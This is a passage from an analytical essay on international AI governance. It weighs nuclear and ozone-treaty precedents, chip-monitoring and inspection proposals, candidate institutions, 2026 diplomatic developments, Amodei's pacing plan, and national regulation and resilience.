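To train a leading model, a company runs a vast number of specialised chips for months. Belfield projected in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Satellites can spot a site that large, but they can't show what the chips are computing. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy or a company can publish. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, but also that AI might help to monitor agreements.

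Better training methods could make the sites harder to find. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train, and inspectors can find any site with at least 10,000. If the number of chips needed halves every year, inspectors could miss the training run after about three years and four months. Belfield acknowledges that the case for controlling chips would be much weaker if training methods improved significantly or companies could spread a training run over many sites.

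The small number of companies is more encouraging. Belfield expected that international rules would need to cover only the five to ten biggest. Many of the steps in making advanced chips can be carried out by only one to three companies, whereas each product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches has between six and 59 manufacturers. A treaty can also control what private companies make, as the ozone treaty did with CFCs through national laws. This weakens a common objection to the nuclear comparison, that private companies lead in AI while governments built the bomb. A bigger difficulty is that other developers soon catch up with the leaders, and some of them publish their models' weights.

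A broad ban on AI would sacrifice large civilian benefits. Inspections would also risk revealing too much, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because the same data centre may hold a company's trade secrets and a government's military work. A model that finds weaknesses in a bank's software can help the bank fix them or help a criminal break in, so inspectors can't easily classify it as civilian or military.

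Nuclear institutions had decades to develop. The IAEA's first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the agency took six years to adopt stronger rules. AI companies now release new models months apart. The ozone treaty's quick adjustments would be a better example to follow, but even they depend on expert reports that can be years apart.

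Governments and experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is and how soon the worst dangers could arrive. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that many now expect this within a decade. The World Internet Conference, a body based in China, reports in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Most were ordinary harms such as privacy violations and security failures, which are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Belfield expects safety tests to supply better evidence. But nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it, and cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments when thresholds of this kind were hidden.

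The biggest difference between AI and the successful cases may be how much a country could gain by cheating. Some writers think the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world, while others expect spies and countermeasures to erase its lead. Suppose a government believes that breaking an agreement would give it a 50% chance of a lead worth 100 units, but also some chance of losing control of AI, a loss of 1,000 units. It would expect to gain from breaking the agreement only if it put the chance of losing control below 5%.

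- If it puts the chance of losing control at 1%, it gains 40 units on average by cheating.
- If it puts the chance at 10%, it loses 50.

The government is better off cheating if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 5%, so agreeing about the danger would also reduce the temptation to cheat. But a government that expects its rival to race anyway will face much of the danger whatever it does, so it may race even if it thinks the chance is 10%.

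The second premise is fairly plausible for the chips and data centres that companies need to train the strongest models. It is much weaker for the models themselves, which are easy to copy and hide, like the seed cultures of a biological weapons programme. The record therefore gives some support for monitoring large training runs while they still need huge sites, but little for trying to control a model once somebody has copied it.

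### What the nuclear comparison can teach

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them acknowledge most of the differences above. Hatz argues that researchers can learn from comparing the two technologies despite their differences, and sometimes because of them.

Researchers have adapted ideas from nuclear strategy to AI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each great power deters the others from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Another group combined models of nuclear arms races and patent races and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner, and that races between closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

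Soviet spies obtained the secrets of the American bomb project despite tight security at Los Alamos. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers shouldn't leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would probably be too close behind to give them time. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that a country will reject a proposal it thinks would make its rival's lead permanent. But governments did seriously discuss giving up control of a powerful technology, which makes it easier to propose something similar for AI.

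Hatz is right that these lessons don't require AI and nuclear technology to be alike, but they don't support the argument from precedent, which requires that similarity. A proposal isn't more likely to work because governments once discussed something equally bold, especially if they rejected it. Hatz also included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and so was likely to find the comparison useful.

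### Four models for an AI institution

Writers have proposed AI versions of several existing institutions, each suited to a different kind of problem.

| Model | Problem it assumes | How someone would check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Mutual restraint | Remote monitoring and inspection of data centres |
| NPT | Mutual restraint, with access to chips as a reward | A register of chips and audits of their owners |
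| CERN | Single best effort | Shared work inside the project, but no check on outsiders |
| ICAO | Coordination, with some weak links | Audits of national regulators |

Belfield's version of the IAEA would set safety standards, monitor companies and help countries share the benefits of AI. Its inspectors would start by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later they might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run, and the inspectors wouldn't need to see what it was computing. If a company had secretly diverted 5% of its chips, challenging 50 of the company's chips at random would have a 92% chance of reaching at least one diverted chip (1 − 0.95^50). Inspectors could also visit data centres to look for tampering. But the challenges would work only on chips the inspectors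 knew about, the same gap that Iraq exploited.

Belfield's second proposal, modelled on the NPT, tries to deal with this. Every advanced chip would have its own number in a register, and auditors would check at random that the chips were where their owners said. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the chips. This import rule resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban, and it would work only while countries needed imported chips, which may not last. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) describes an exhibition in Shanghai in July that displayed walls of chips made without any American parts. An NPT for AI could also seem as unfair as the original, since the countries that already had the technology would decide who else could have it. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the nuclear treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other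 and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They think the leading AI powers don't yet share such an interest.

A CERN for AI would pool money and talent in one project. Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested in 2023 that such an international project could work on AI safety. Belfield proposes a more ambitious partnership between companies and governments, led by the United States and its allies, that would eventually take over the largest training runs. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one company or one country. But China might well see the partnership as its rivals' effort to win a race, and Chinese companies could continue their work outside it. Rivals can also easily support CERN because its research is open and civilian, whereas a project that built the world's most powerful AI would have to keep its weights secret. A project limited to safety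 research could publish much more of its work.

Robert Trager and colleagues prefer an organisation closer to the International Civil Aviation Organization. It would certify that a country regulates its AI companies properly, instead of inspecting the companies itself, and other countries could refuse to trade AI products and chips with countries that failed. International inspectors would see fewer secrets, and countries could use their own laws. But a single badly regulated AI company might be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas aviation can tolerate some weak national regulators.

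Hatz found that many researchers reject copying any single institution and expect several overlapping ones. That seems sensible because sharing safety research and stopping a secret training run are different kinds of problem.

### What exists at the end of 2026

The newest institution is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not the United States. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Neither report mentions inspectors or limits on what members may build. The organisation may give poorer countries more access to AI and more say in its rules, but it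 is far too new to judge by results.

The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel published a preliminary report at the first dialogue, in Geneva in July. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the report's evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. If governments come to trust the panel, it could narrow their disagreement about the danger, as the IPCC did for climate change. But that took the IPCC about three decades, and governments still didn't cut emissions fast enough.

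A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on handling severe risks. Outsiders could check whether they did, though each company could decide most of what its policy said. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Belfield recommended a permanent secretariat, because each host government runs its own summit and nobody has the job of following up on earlier promises.

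Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to get a "Manchester Compact" agreed in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the prime minister's office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). Independent checks would go further than most existing measures, if governments agreed on who would carry them out. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports British leadership but notes that the plan needs the United States and China.

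By the earlier criteria, these institutions have so far produced meetings, reports and promises. The summits may have led some companies to publish safety policies, but the companies also had other reasons to, such as reassuring customers and heading off stricter laws. No international body can yet inspect a data centre without the host government's permission or stop a training run. Governments could still build on what they have, as they did with the IAEA's early safeguards and the ozone treaty's first weak limits, but both of those began with binding rules that governments could later tighten.

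### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, set out one of the most detailed plans for slowing AI down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for legislation requiring companies with the most advanced models to assess their risks, allow outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training runs, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

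David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has got its regulator to serve the industry's interests, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, and the leaders may gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) had already argued that people should take Anthropic's warnings seriously, but not let them become cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

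But a rule can be good even if the companies backing it stand to gain. American chemical companies had commercial reasons for backing limits on CFCs, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. A better test is whom the rules would hold back. The waiting period would mainly restrict companies that already had very strong models, including Anthropic, which counts against the charge. Expensive evaluations could favour large companies unless small developers were exempt, and evaluators would need to be independent of the companies they worked in. Whether the charge is right therefore depends on details that legislators would have to settle.

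Another weakness of the plan is that an American law wouldn't bind companies in China. A company that waited 90 days before each of two new models would fall about six months behind a rival that didn't wait. One company can do even less by itself. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

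### Those who expect agreement only after a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. The nuclear hotline and the Chernobyl conventions give this some support, though both drew on plans that officials already had.

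Opportunities for agreement can also close quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a period when governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed extreme, and even then the Baruch Plan soon failed. This is a good reason to draft agreements and test ways of verifying them now, even for someone who expects no agreement before a crisis. A crisis might also lead governments to blame each other and speed up their own programmes, and if the first disaster were an irreversible loss of control, nobody could use it as a lesson.

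### Those who see the US–China divide as decisive

ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that hopes for a global approach depend on the US and China, and that each sees the other as the problem. They have made some progress this year. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This is close to the shared interest that Boudreaux and colleagues see behind the NPT, since both governments would be safer if terrorists had no access to such models.

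In September the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In their statements, the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while China used "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

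When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to set minimum safety rules, but the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports just before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

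The incident channel resembles the nuclear hotline, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who will staff it or what will happen after an alert. Governments may also delay reporting AI incidents for the same reason they delay reporting disease outbreaks. A government that admits to a serious incident reveals a weakness, and perhaps how capable its models are, while the other country gets most of the benefit of the warning.

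Any limit on the most powerful AI systems does seem to depend on the United States and China. An agreement between them could achieve a lot even if no other country joined, but one that left either out would achieve little. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into a race. If they are right, the two countries may face something closer to a coordination problem than a prisoner's dilemma. But China's leaders could change course, and the United States would need a way to notice in time.

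### Those who prefer national law or resilience

A country can regulate its own companies without waiting for its rivals. California, Illinois and New York have passed laws requiring leading AI developers to disclose how they deal with catastrophic risks. California's law already requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York's will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

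Hatz found that researchers were fairly optimistic about this kind of regulation, because governments have long experience of making nuclear power and aviation safer. Some researchers would require a developer to show in advance that its risks were below a set limit, as nuclear power station operators must. National laws can also prepare the way for a treaty. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans, for example, came nine years before the Montreal Protocol. An international inspectorate would be little use to a government with no power over its own AI companies.

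In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect how quickly AI affects the world to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on what the models can do. A more resilient society would fix weak software, keep backups of important systems and watch for new diseases. A country that protects its own hospitals and power grid gets much of the benefit itself, so it has less reason to free ride. Resilience also helps against models that people have already copied, which inspectors can do little about.

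But defenders need time to prepare, and a new model may help attackers before most hospitals have patched their software. Resilience would also help much less against a superintelligent system working to defeat a country's defences, and a mistake made abroad could expose the country to such a system.
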